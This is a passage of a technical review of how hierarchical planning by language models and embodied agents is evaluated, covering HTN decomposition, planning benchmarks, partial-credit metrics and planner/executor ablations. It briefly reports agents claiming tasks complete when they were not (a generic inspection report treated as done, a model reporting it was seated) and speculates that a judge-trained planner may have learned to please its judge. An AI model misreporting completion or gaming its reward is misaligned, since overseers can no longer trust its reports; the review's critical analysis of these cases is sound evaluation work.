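Hierarchical task networks provide one. Besides primitive actions, they contain compound tasks, such as "make toast", which an agent can't carry out until a method divides them into smaller tasks. Ordering constraints say which of those smaller tasks must come before which. *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction* (2020) compares methods to the rules of a grammar, which rewrite a phrase as smaller phrases until only words are left. Here are three methods for the example, with the five tea steps from before:

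```
serve tea and toast -> make tea, make toast, I carry to table
make tea            -> A boil water, B bag in cup, C pour,
                       D wait, E remove bag
make toast          -> F bread in toaster, G toast it, H butter it
```

In this version, each method fixes the order from left to right. Applying all three gives the plan A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I. A decomposition tree records which method divided which task. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) describes the tree as having the original task at the root and the primitive actions as leaves.

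*Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) sets two conditions for a hierarchical solution. The sequence of actions must be executable, and it must be possible to obtain it from the original task by applying the methods. This sequence meets only the first condition:

```
A boil water, B bag in cup, C pour, F bread in toaster, G toast it,
D wait, E remove bag, H butter it, I carry to table
```

A plan that toasts the bread while the tea brews fails as a hierarchical plan, even though it has the same nine actions and gets the tea and toast to the table. Many people would prefer it because the two tasks overlap, but the top method finishes the tea before starting the toast. If that method left the tasks unordered, their steps could mix, and 56 sequences would pass instead of one. A plan that heated the water in a microwave would still fail, because no method includes that action.

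Such a failure is useful to catch when the methods record a company's rules, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking, because the final state alone might not show that an agent had skipped the check. But the test is rejecting a good plan if the methods only record one cook's habits.

The definition can also accept a plan that misses the goal, because it uses the original task in place of the usual description of the goal. If the toast method left out the butter, a plan for dry toast would pass. An evaluator should therefore check the final state as well as the derivation.

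Asking the model for its decomposition tree also makes its plan easier to check. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) treats plan verification as a separate problem, in which a program receives only the actions and must find out whether any decomposition produces them. If the program also receives the tree, it only has to check each branch against a method.

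### Early work with wikiHow

Before researchers tested chatbots on formal hierarchies, some built multi-level procedures from how-to articles. In *Show Me More Details*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) noticed that one wikiHow article often explains a step in another. An article on making videos might include the step "purchase a camera", and another article might explain how to choose one. Linking the step to the second article adds a level below it, and repeating the process adds more.

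Their program had to link 1.5 million steps to more than 110,000 articles. It first used embeddings to find the 30 most similar titles for each step, then had a slower model compare the step with each title. They tested it on some of the roughly 21,000 steps that wikiHow's editors had linked by hand. The program ranked the editors' choice first in 55.4% of cases, up from 35.8% with embeddings alone. The right article was among the 30 candidates only 72.5% of the time, so the slower model could not have scored higher than that.

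Errors accumulate with depth. If each link is right 55.4% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of two links is right about 31% of the time. This probably understates how useful the hierarchy is, because an article the editors didn't choose may also explain the step. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers rate the links, though the workers didn't carry out the tasks.

The program also had to decide which steps to leave unlinked, since a step like "go to a store" needs no article. When it was allowed to label steps as unlinkable, it did so too often, and its accuracy on the editors' links fell to 50.4%. But the workers found its suggestions less helpful for the steps it had labelled this way, so it had learned something about where the hierarchy should end.

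In *Take a Break in the Middle*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2023) built a dataset that divides each goal into subgoals and each subgoal into steps. They found that dividing a goal into subgoals was slightly harder for a model than naming the subgoals when given the steps in groups. A test that supplies the steps may therefore overestimate how well a model can plan from the top down.

### A language model against a dedicated solver

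*A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much stricter test, a benchmark of 22 domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and the card game Freecell. The paper reports results for only 15 of them because time and computing power were limited.

They used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, an open model from 2024, without worked examples, feedback or repeated attempts. It had to write both a plan and its decomposition, which the competition's own verifier then checked:

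| Check | Problems that passed |
|---|---|
| The plan is in the required format | 190 |
| The plan runs and reaches the goal | 25 |
| The decomposition is in the required format | 16 |
| The decomposition is correct and fits the plan | 0 |

The paper gives a total of 614 problems, but the figures for the 15 domains add up to 534. The model produced a correct plan for 4.7% of the problems if the total is 534.

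For comparison, the paper lists the competition scores of PandaDealer, the solver that won this track. The paper gives its average as 0.80, but the 15 rows average 0.75. A score of 1 means that its plans were at least as efficient as the reference plans, so these figures aren't success rates. PandaDealer was far better overall, but its worst domain, Freecell, where it scored 0.13, accounted for 18 of the language model's 25 correct plans.

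The score of zero is weaker evidence about hierarchy than it looks, because the verifier could read only 16 decompositions. A model that gets one in twenty of its readable decompositions right would score zero out of 16 about 44% of the time. Most of the failures came earlier, when the model didn't follow the format.

One result does suggest that the model has difficulty with hierarchy. It often produced correct plans and readable decompositions for different problems, so it rarely met both requirements at once. Puerta-Merino and colleagues attribute this to the fixed amount of computation a language model can do. That explanation fits a model that answers immediately better than it fits a reasoning model, which can write more before answering a harder question.

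### Having the model write the methods

The competition problems came with methods, but most real instructions don't, so a second study had a language model write them. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash plain-English descriptions of 2,270 tasks from PlanBench, an older planning benchmark. For each task, Gemini wrote a flat planning model in PDDL and a hierarchical one in HDDL, which extends PDDL with compound tasks and methods. An ordinary planner then searched for a plan.

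| Stage reached | Flat (PDDL) | Hierarchical (HDDL) |
|---|---|---|
| A program could extract the parts | 757 (33.3%) | 903 (39.8%) |
| The planner could load the model | 461 (20.3%) | 30 (1.3%) |
| The planner found a plan | 401 (17.7%) | 17 (0.75%) |

The flat and hierarchical versions did about equally well at the first stage. At the second, the planner could load 61% of the remaining flat models but only 3% of the remaining hierarchical ones.

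PlanBench describes every action and its restrictions but no compound tasks or methods. Gemini therefore mostly had to translate for the flat version, but for the hierarchical version it had to invent a hierarchy and then write it in a less common language. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from inventing the hierarchy and how much from the language, so the gap doesn't mean that hierarchy makes the job 20 times harder.

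Formatting also affected the results. None of the 600 hierarchical answers for Blocksworld, where a robot stacks blocks, got past the first stage, compared with 423 of the 600 for Mystery, the same puzzle with obscure names. A model is unlikely to understand a puzzle better when the names are obscure, so the failure probably came from how Gemini wrote about blocks and tables. In one example from the paper, the program couldn't read the phrase "a table called ?t".

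Some of the 17 solvable models may still be wrong. Puerta-Merino and colleagues show one in which the method for moving a block to the table leaves out unstacking it. The planner still finds a plan, but the plan is probably incomplete. Comparing the plan with a reference doesn't establish whether the model is correct, because a faulty model can produce the expected plan by luck and a correct model can produce a different one.

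### Sharing the work with a planner

In *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025), an ordinary hierarchical planner handles most of the decomposition and calls ChatGPT only when its own methods fail. For example, a planner with a method for making tea but none for making toast would plan the tea as usual, then send ChatGPT the toast task, the current state and the available actions. ChatGPT suggests a decomposition, and a second request turns it into a list of primitive actions.

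The planner then adds a "verifier task", an action that changes nothing but is possible only if the toast is ready. If ChatGPT's suggestion omits putting the bread in the toaster, the verifier task is impossible and the planner rejects the suggestion. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that any plan the system returns achieves its tasks. The proof holds only if someone has described the intended effects correctly, and it doesn't guarantee that the system will find a plan.

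The researchers tested the system on one problem in each of three domains: package delivery, household chores and a drone rescue. They removed one method at a time, then all the methods for one task at a time, and allowed up to five attempts. The system eventually found a plan for every solvable version. Some versions needed no help from ChatGPT because the missing method covered a case that never arose. Others were less reliable, and one delivery test succeeded only on the fifth attempt. When a problem had no solution, ChatGPT still suggested actions, but the verifier tasks caught them. The paper also describes a test with every method removed, which would have shown how ChatGPT performs alone, but the results table has no row for it.

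These results are encouraging for reliability, but ChatGPT only fills gaps in a tree that people designed, using flat lists of actions, and never builds a hierarchy itself. The system also drops the requirement that plans come from the given methods. If the tea method were missing and a microwave were available, ChatHTN could accept microwaved tea, because its verifier tasks check results, not procedures. This is acceptable when making breakfast, but it could be a problem where the methods exist to enforce rules.

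The model can also share the work by guiding the planner's search. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) had nine models write heuristics, short programs that estimate how many actions a partial plan still needs. The planner uses these estimates to decide which option to try next. For a warehouse task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a heuristic that counted the crates on top of the one needed and added four actions for each. A bad estimate can slow the search but can't make an invalid plan valid.

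The test had 180 problems in seven domains, all with fixed-order methods:

| Source of the heuristic | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to finish each remaining task | 132 |
| Number of landmarks still to reach | 130 |
| Language models, with the model and search method chosen in advance | 143 |
| Language models, choosing the best result afterwards | 155 |
| Best version of PANDA, a leading hierarchical planner | 153 |

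A landmark is a fact or task that every solution must include. The 143 is the fairest figure for what the language models add, but it is still slightly too high because it counts the best of the chosen model's several heuristics on each problem. PANDA is a separate program, so its higher score may reflect better software as well as better heuristics.

The models' heuristics helped most where the difficulty of a task depended on the current situation. In Barman, a domain about mixing drinks, the planner needed a median of 2% as many search steps with the best of these heuristics as with the cheapest-way heuristic. In Towers, at most one method applied at any moment, so the planner had few choices for a heuristic to improve.

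Many of the models' failures were unrelated to planning. Of the 928 programs they wrote, 365 didn't fit the planner's interface, most often because they required an input that the planner doesn't supply at that point. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no usable heuristic in five of the six domains where they were tried, but this doesn't show that they understood hierarchy less well than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 112 problems.

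### Local actions and necessary subgoals

Landmarks are also relevant to decomposition without a planner. The key nodes that Pan and colleagues marked in their web tasks are effectively landmarks, and a model that can identify them can pick out the subgoals it can't avoid. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether identifying landmarks is a different ability from judging single actions.

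The study used 1,040 questions of eight types from ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark based on flat PDDL problems. Some questions concern one action at a time, such as whether pouring is possible now and what it would change. Others require considering the whole problem, such as whether a fact can ever become true or what must happen in every successful plan. Eleven open models with up to 27 billion parameters answered directly, after written reasoning, or with files for keeping track of a search.

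To find out how many abilities the answers reflected, the team used item response theory, a method from educational testing. With a single ability θ and a question of difficulty b, the probability p of a correct answer is:

```
p = σ(θ − b),   where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

The version that fitted best has two abilities and multiplies the results:

```
p = σ(θ1 − b1) × σ(θ2 − b2)
```

If a model has a 95% chance of getting the local part of a question right and a 10% chance of getting the global part right, its chance of answering the whole question correctly is 9.5%. Strength in one ability therefore can't make up for weakness in the other. This two-ability version predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for a single-ability version. The gain is small, and the changes in the two abilities are more interesting evidence.

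Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which concerns single actions, from structural enumeration, which concerns what is reachable or necessary. Among the Qwen3.5 models, operational reasoning rose steeply with size (a coefficient of 4.34), while structural enumeration barely changed (0.07). Written reasoning raised the operational score by 1.81 and lowered the structural score by 0.39. If this holds for larger models, the usual ways of improving a model would make it better at checking steps but not much better at finding the subgoals that every plan needs.

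The team then tried giving Qwen3.5-27B different kinds of help. These are its scores on the structural questions, in percentages:

| Question type | Written reasoning only | Writes a program to list the possible states | Receives the complete list | Keeps notes from earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can this fact become true? | 56.9 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| What must every plan include? | 53.8 | 22.3 | 52.3 | 65.4 |
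| Which actions can never happen? | 6.9 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 7.7 |

The paper concludes that the model can use such a list but can't produce one. The first row supports this, but the complete list didn't help with the questions about landmarks, where ordinary notes helped more. With 130 questions of each type, the three-point gain in the last row is only four questions. The programs failed mainly because the model described the problem incorrectly in code, and whenever a program listed the states correctly, the model gave the right answer. Part of the model's weakness in producing lists is therefore difficulty with formal description.

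### Hierarchy or notation?

Formal notation is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models in flat planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports results on 360 new PDDL problems, some with plans of more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best dedicated planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. GPT-3.5 had solved none. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without help on four sets of PlanBench tasks.

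The unreadable answers in the two 2025 studies of hierarchical planning are therefore poor evidence about current models, as are the interface errors in the heuristics, which a short round of corrections might have fixed. But high scores on flat problems, where a model reads PDDL and writes a list of actions, don't show that it can invent a method or justify its actions with a tree, because flat problems require neither.

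Those two jobs would be difficult in any notation. A method for making toast written in plain English still has to cover frozen bread, and the actions still have to both work and fit the level above. Ordering the steps is also difficult, because a constraint near the top of the tree can rule out a sequence that looks sensible at a lower level, as it did with the toast.

*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tests compliance with nested instructions rather than decomposition, because the prompt supplies the whole hierarchy. It asks for documents with requirements inside requirements, such as a report whose summary contains a highlights section of exactly one sentence. GPT-5.5 met every requirement in 86.7% of prompts with no nesting and 35.3% of those with three levels. Depth may not explain the part of this decline between one and three levels. GPT-5.5 met 59.8% of individual requirements with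 one level of nesting and 66.9% with three, so it may have met every requirement less often in the deeper prompts mainly because they contained more requirements.

An experiment could separate difficulty with notation from difficulty with hierarchy by giving a model the same tasks in four versions. The model would either receive the methods or have to invent them, and it would answer in either plain English or HDDL. If it failed only in HDDL, the problem would be notation. If it failed in both languages, but only when it had to invent the methods, the problem would be hierarchy.

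Deeper trees usually contain more actions, so the effect of depth needs to be tested separately. An evaluator could arrange the same nine breakfast actions under one, two or three levels and see whether success falls. The evaluator could also compare asking for the whole tree at once with asking for one level at a time. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) makes the latter comparison for nested plans and records the greatest depth at which a request for the whole tree still succeeds at least half the time.

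## Separating planning errors from execution errors in agents

When a household robot fails to serve tea, the failure alone doesn't show whether it planned badly or dropped the cup. Partial credit helps by showing how far the robot got. An evaluator can also replace either the planning or the execution part of the system with a perfect one, so that any remaining errors must come from the other part.

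### Credit for each completed subgoal

Benchmarks give partial credit in different ways. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the subtask completion rate, which is the share of subtasks the agent completes in each task, averaged over all tasks. People divide each task into subtasks that an evaluator can verify from a record of the run.

BEHAVIOR, one of the two simulators behind the Embodied Agent Interface, also has a yearly competition in which teams control a simulated robot from its camera images. It ranks them by Q-score, which BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* defines as follows, before averaging over tasks:

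```
Q = goal conditions true at the end of the run / all goal conditions
```

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* calls these conditions "sub-goals", but they are parts of the final goal rather than intermediate states. If the goal is to have a cup, a plate and a teapot on the table, a robot that puts two of them there scores 0.67, while one that picks up all three but puts none on the table scores 0.

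Partial credit can be much higher than full success. Suppose a task has five subgoals, and an agent has an independent 90% chance of completing each one:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of subgoals completed | 0.9 | 90% |
| Average share completed before the first failure | (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) / 5 | 74% |
| Full success | 0.9⁵ | 59% |

With ten subgoals, the agent would still complete 90% of them on average, but full success would fall to 35%.

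Real subgoals are rarely independent. A robot that can't pick up the cup can't put it on the table either, so one failure causes others. Failures also concentrate in harder tasks. In the example, 90% of runs would complete every subgoal if all the failures fell in the same tenth of the runs, but only 50% would if no run had more than one failure. The average share of completed subgoals would be 90% in both cases.

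In practice, subtask failures seem to cluster in the same tasks. The best model that Ji and colleagues tested, Gemini 4 Argon, completed 78.9% of subtasks, and tasks had an average of 4.72 subtasks each. It finished 67.4% of the tasks, but would have finished only about a third if subtask failures were independent.

### How partial credit can flatter an agent

An agent that always completes four of five subgoals scores 80% on subgoal completion without ever finishing a task. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, report a smaller gap for the system that came second in the 2026 BEHAVIOR competition. It had a Q-score of 0.615 on the hidden test but fully succeeded in only 41.2% of runs.

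The choice of measure can also change the ranking. On the public tasks in 2025, the winning team had a Q-score of 0.26 and completed 11.2% of runs. The runner-up had a lower Q-score, 0.18, but completed 14.4%. (On the hidden test, the winner was slightly ahead on both.)

The value of a partial result depends on the task. Putting two of three dishes on the table is useful, but loading a washing machine without starting it leaves the clothes dirty.

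Q-score also doesn't show whether the robot can plan. Teams in the 2026 competition received 200 human demonstrations of each task, so a controller could learn the usual sequence without working it out from an instruction. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system whose trained controller scored 0.604 on the public tasks. Adding a model that diagnosed failures and suggested corrections raised the score to 0.641, so most of it came from the controller.

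### Replacing one part with a perfect one

Giving web agents expert plans was one way to remove planning errors from a test. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces each part of the agent in turn. In its simulated smart home, a robot can operate appliances by hand or through software commands. To wash a shirt, for example, the robot must load the machine and close the door, but it can then start the cycle by pressing a button or sending a command.

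The 40 tasks come from a survey of what people would ask such a robot to do, and human demonstrations of them averaged 9.9 subtasks. A language model processes the camera images every five seconds and chooses the next subtask, such as going to the dishwasher. A learned controller then turns the subtask into movement. The team tested two controllers, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, after training them further on 340 demonstrations.

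Each controller ran alone, with a planner, and with a planner that could send commands. None of these six versions completed any of the 120 test runs, so the success rate couldn't distinguish between them or show why they failed.

For the replacement tests, Pyo and colleagues used one run per task and measured "Progress". This is the share of the correct plan that the agent completes before the first subtask it never completes. The results are in percentages:

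| Planner | Executor | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | π0.5 | 6.3 |
| Perfect, with software commands | π0.5 | 24.2 |
| Perfect | GR00T N1.7 | 9.2 |
| Perfect, with software commands | GR00T N1.7 | 17.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Perfect | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Perfect | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Perfect | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Perfect | 46.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Perfect | 57.3 |
| Perfect | Perfect | 100.0 |

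When an agent is given a perfect plan, any remaining failure must come from the controller. Without software commands, π0.5's Progress was about the same with perfect plans (6.3%) as with plans from Qwen3-VL-8B (6.6%). With commands, perfect plans raised its Progress from 9.2% to 24.2%. But the perfect planner also sent the right commands, so the controller didn't have to press small buttons, and the gain doesn't mean that the robot moved any better. Only one of the 160 runs with perfect plans completed the whole plan.

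Scripted actions complete every physical subtask the planner outputs, which separates planning errors from execution errors. A failure at a door, for example, probably means that the planner didn't output a step to open it when necessary. GPT-6 Luna did best but completed only 57.3% of the plan on average before getting stuck. Its failures were spread fairly evenly across placing objects, operating devices, moving around and using doors.

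Planning in this test includes decomposing the instruction, interpreting the camera images, keeping track of what has been done and checking the state of the appliances. A model could identify all the right subgoals and still fail because it misread a display.

Current models can also probably do better than the 57.3%. GPT-6 Luna came last of the 12 models that Ji and colleagues tested, far behind GPT-6 Astra, and *PAIR* doesn't test any of the strongest ones as planners.

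Testing only one replacement could be misleading about how much planning matters. Giving π0.5 perfect plans, without commands, made little difference because the robot was failing too early for better plans to help. Once execution was perfect, the choice of planner made a difference of almost 50 points.

Swapping in a perfect planner or a perfect executor is unlikely to reveal problems in how the two parts work together. In the ordinary runs without commands, the planner never chose to wait or to let the current subtask continue. More than 80% of the instructions it replaced had been in effect for only five seconds, although the controllers typically needed over 20 seconds to pick something up. A perfect planner wouldn't interrupt the controller like this, and a perfect executor wouldn't fail because of the interruptions.

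### The newest models, with movement made easier

*EmbodiedExploreGym* comes close to perfect execution by giving models tools that find routes and move the agent. Its 307 tasks take place in 11 indoor and outdoor scenes. An agent might have to get instructions from one character, inspect an object and report to someone else. These are some of the results, in percentages:

| Model | Tasks completed | Subtasks completed |
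|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.4 | 78.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.5 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.2 | 76.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.3 | 70.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52.8 | 69.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.0 | 60.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14.0 | 37.6 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed more subtasks than GPT-6 Astra but finished six fewer of the 307 tasks. The two measures therefore rank the models differently, although the small difference in finished tasks could be due to chance.

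The gap between subtask and whole-task completion was especially large when models had to remember earlier observations. On these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 71.5% of subtasks but only 40.4% of whole tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed slightly more subtasks (75.5%) but many more whole tasks (63.5%).

Ji and colleagues also replaced the agent's knowledge of its surroundings with a complete map labelled with what was where. This raised GPT-6 Sol's success rate from 52.8% to 73.0%, higher than any model achieved without the map. Many of its failures therefore came from not knowing where things were. GPT-6 Luna improved only from 14.0% to 19.2%, so it must have had other serious problems.

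The team had GPT-6 Astra review Gemini 4 Argon's 100 unsuccessful runs to find out why they failed. The review attributed 63% of the failures to earlier mistakes that the agent hadn't fixed, 15% to the tools or environment, 12% to interaction errors and 10% to a bad decision at the moment of failure. This shows that mistakes often carry over to later stages, but it doesn't separate planning errors from execution errors, because the earlier mistakes could have been either.

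### When subgoals succeed but the task fails

In one of these failed tasks, an agent had to write an inspection report. It never found out what the report should cover, so it submitted a generic one that left out the structural details the task required. When the recipient acknowledged the report, the agent took this as confirmation that the task was complete.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, found similar cases in the Embodied Agent Arena, which collects tasks from many existing benchmarks. It includes 157 planning tasks, such as household chores and simulated science experiments, and 182 manipulation tasks, in which models control robot arms. These are the success rates of some of the ten models, in percentages:

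| Model | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 80.3 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1 | 44.0 |
| Fable | 63.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31.2 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-27B | 19.1 | 11.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was best at manipulation but well behind Astra at planning, so one score doesn't predict the other well. However, the gap between the two scores doesn't measure execution errors, because the tasks are different.

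A subgoal can fail over a small detail. In one task, the agent had to clean some soap and put it in the bath. DeepSeek cleaned it and put it in an object called "Bathtub", but met only one of the three goal conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same at first, then moved the soap to "BathtubBasin" and met all three. A person might have accepted either placement, so DeepSeek's error is partly a failure to use the simulator's names.

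None of the ten models passed any of the eight tasks that required sitting down. In seven of the eight, Gemini 4 Argon came within 20 centimetres of the target and issued a "sit" action. On one task with a couch, it reported that it was seated and stopped, but the official checker did not count it as seated. The checker's output doesn't show which condition was unmet, so we can't tell how far the model was from sitting properly. Because all ten models failed these tasks, the controls or the checker may also be partly at fault.

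Long sequences show how progress can run out. In CALVIN, a set of robot-arm tasks, each sequence has five goals that the agent must achieve in order. These are the numbers of sequences, out of ten, in which some of the models reached the first and third goals:

| Model | First goal | Third goal |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 7 or 8 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 or 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 or 8 | 4 |
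| Sol | 7 or 8 | 1 |
| Fable | 7 or 8 | 0 |

The models would seem about equally good if judged only on the first goal. Even among the 18 runs across all ten models that reached the fourth goal, only nine completed the fifth.

Sometimes an agent has to repeat work. In one sequence, DeepSeek tried to carry a block to the stacking site, but the block ended up back near the surface. DeepSeek spent 11 rounds retrieving the block before it could start stacking. It finished in 37 rounds, compared with 18 for Claude Opus 5.5. Neither full success nor credit for subgoals reflects this difference.

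An agent can fix its code errors and still fail the task, so counting successful repairs would greatly overstate how well it performs. In 65 of the 100 CALVIN runs, the model's code produced an error. The model later ran working code in 62 of these runs but completed the whole sequence in only three.

### Instructions that leave the subgoals unstated

*TGPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares instructions like "Clean up the house for a festival gathering", which mentions no objects or subgoals, with more explicit ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to turn an instruction into a series of subgoals in PDDL. An ordinary planning program then finds the actions, so the model mainly has to choose the right subgoals.

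Qwen first learned from examples, then practised on its own. When an attempt scored badly, another model corrected the written steps. Qwen then produced new subgoals from the corrected steps and learned from both attempts.

The main test has three groups of tasks:

- Easy: short requests that name the action and the object, such as bringing someone a towel.
- Complex: explicit instructions that need 15.6 actions on average. One asks the robot to fetch a portable stove and a saucepan, put them on the kitchen island, fill the pan with water and turn on the stove.
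- Abstract: requests averaging 6.4 words, such as the one about the festival, that need about 20 actions.

These are the scores, in percentages. SayPlan is an earlier system that prompts a language model to divide up a task and revise its plan. The last three rows are versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different training:

| Method | Easy | Complex | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.3 | 24.6 | 9.1 |
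| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0 | 16.8 | 19.9 |
| SayPlan | 47.5 | 33.5 | 22.4 |
| Learning from examples | 83.2 | 71.1 | 38.1 |
| Examples, then practice without corrections | 84.1 | 76.0 | 51.1 |
| Examples, then practice with corrections (TGPO) | 88.1 | 77.3 | 70.2 |

Comparing the complex and abstract tasks is most useful because both need long plans. The version that learned only from examples scored 33 points lower on abstract tasks than on complex ones, while TGPO scored seven points lower. Correcting the steps added 1.3 points on complex tasks and 19.1 on abstract ones. A model can largely translate an instruction into subgoals when the instruction states what to do, but when it doesn't, deciding what the task involves becomes a much larger part of the problem.

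The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are weak evidence about current models. Both are from 2025, and Liu and colleagues ran them with little or no extended reasoning. The models also had to write actions directly, without a planning program. TGPO scored 70.2% on abstract tasks with the planning program and 44.1% when it wrote actions directly, so the program probably accounts for part of the gap between TGPO and the two models.

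Liu and colleagues call these scores success rates, but they can include partial credit. A plan scores zero if any subgoal is impossible. Otherwise, a language model rates how well the plan satisfies the instruction on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 70.2% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 70.2% of the plans would satisfy the user.

Some judgement is unavoidable with abstract requests, since two people might disagree about whether a house is ready for a festival. But training also rewarded plans for completing the task, and if a similar judge provided that reward, the model may have partly learned to write plans that the judge scores highly. Tasks written by people help check whether the training carries over to real requests. TGPO scored 73.6% on 50 of these tasks, which averaged 5.7 words, although a language model judged these plans too.

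Liu and colleagues also tested the planner with a simulated robot on ten new tasks that recombined skills the robot had already learned. The planning program found 90% of the plans feasible, but task completion was only 36%. A single learned controller without the planner reached 23%.

The team attributes the gap between 90% and 36% mainly to the robot's controller. This is plausible, since the controllers in *PAIR* did badly even with perfect plans. However, a feasible plan can still leave out something the user wanted. Running the same plans with perfect execution would show how many complete the task.
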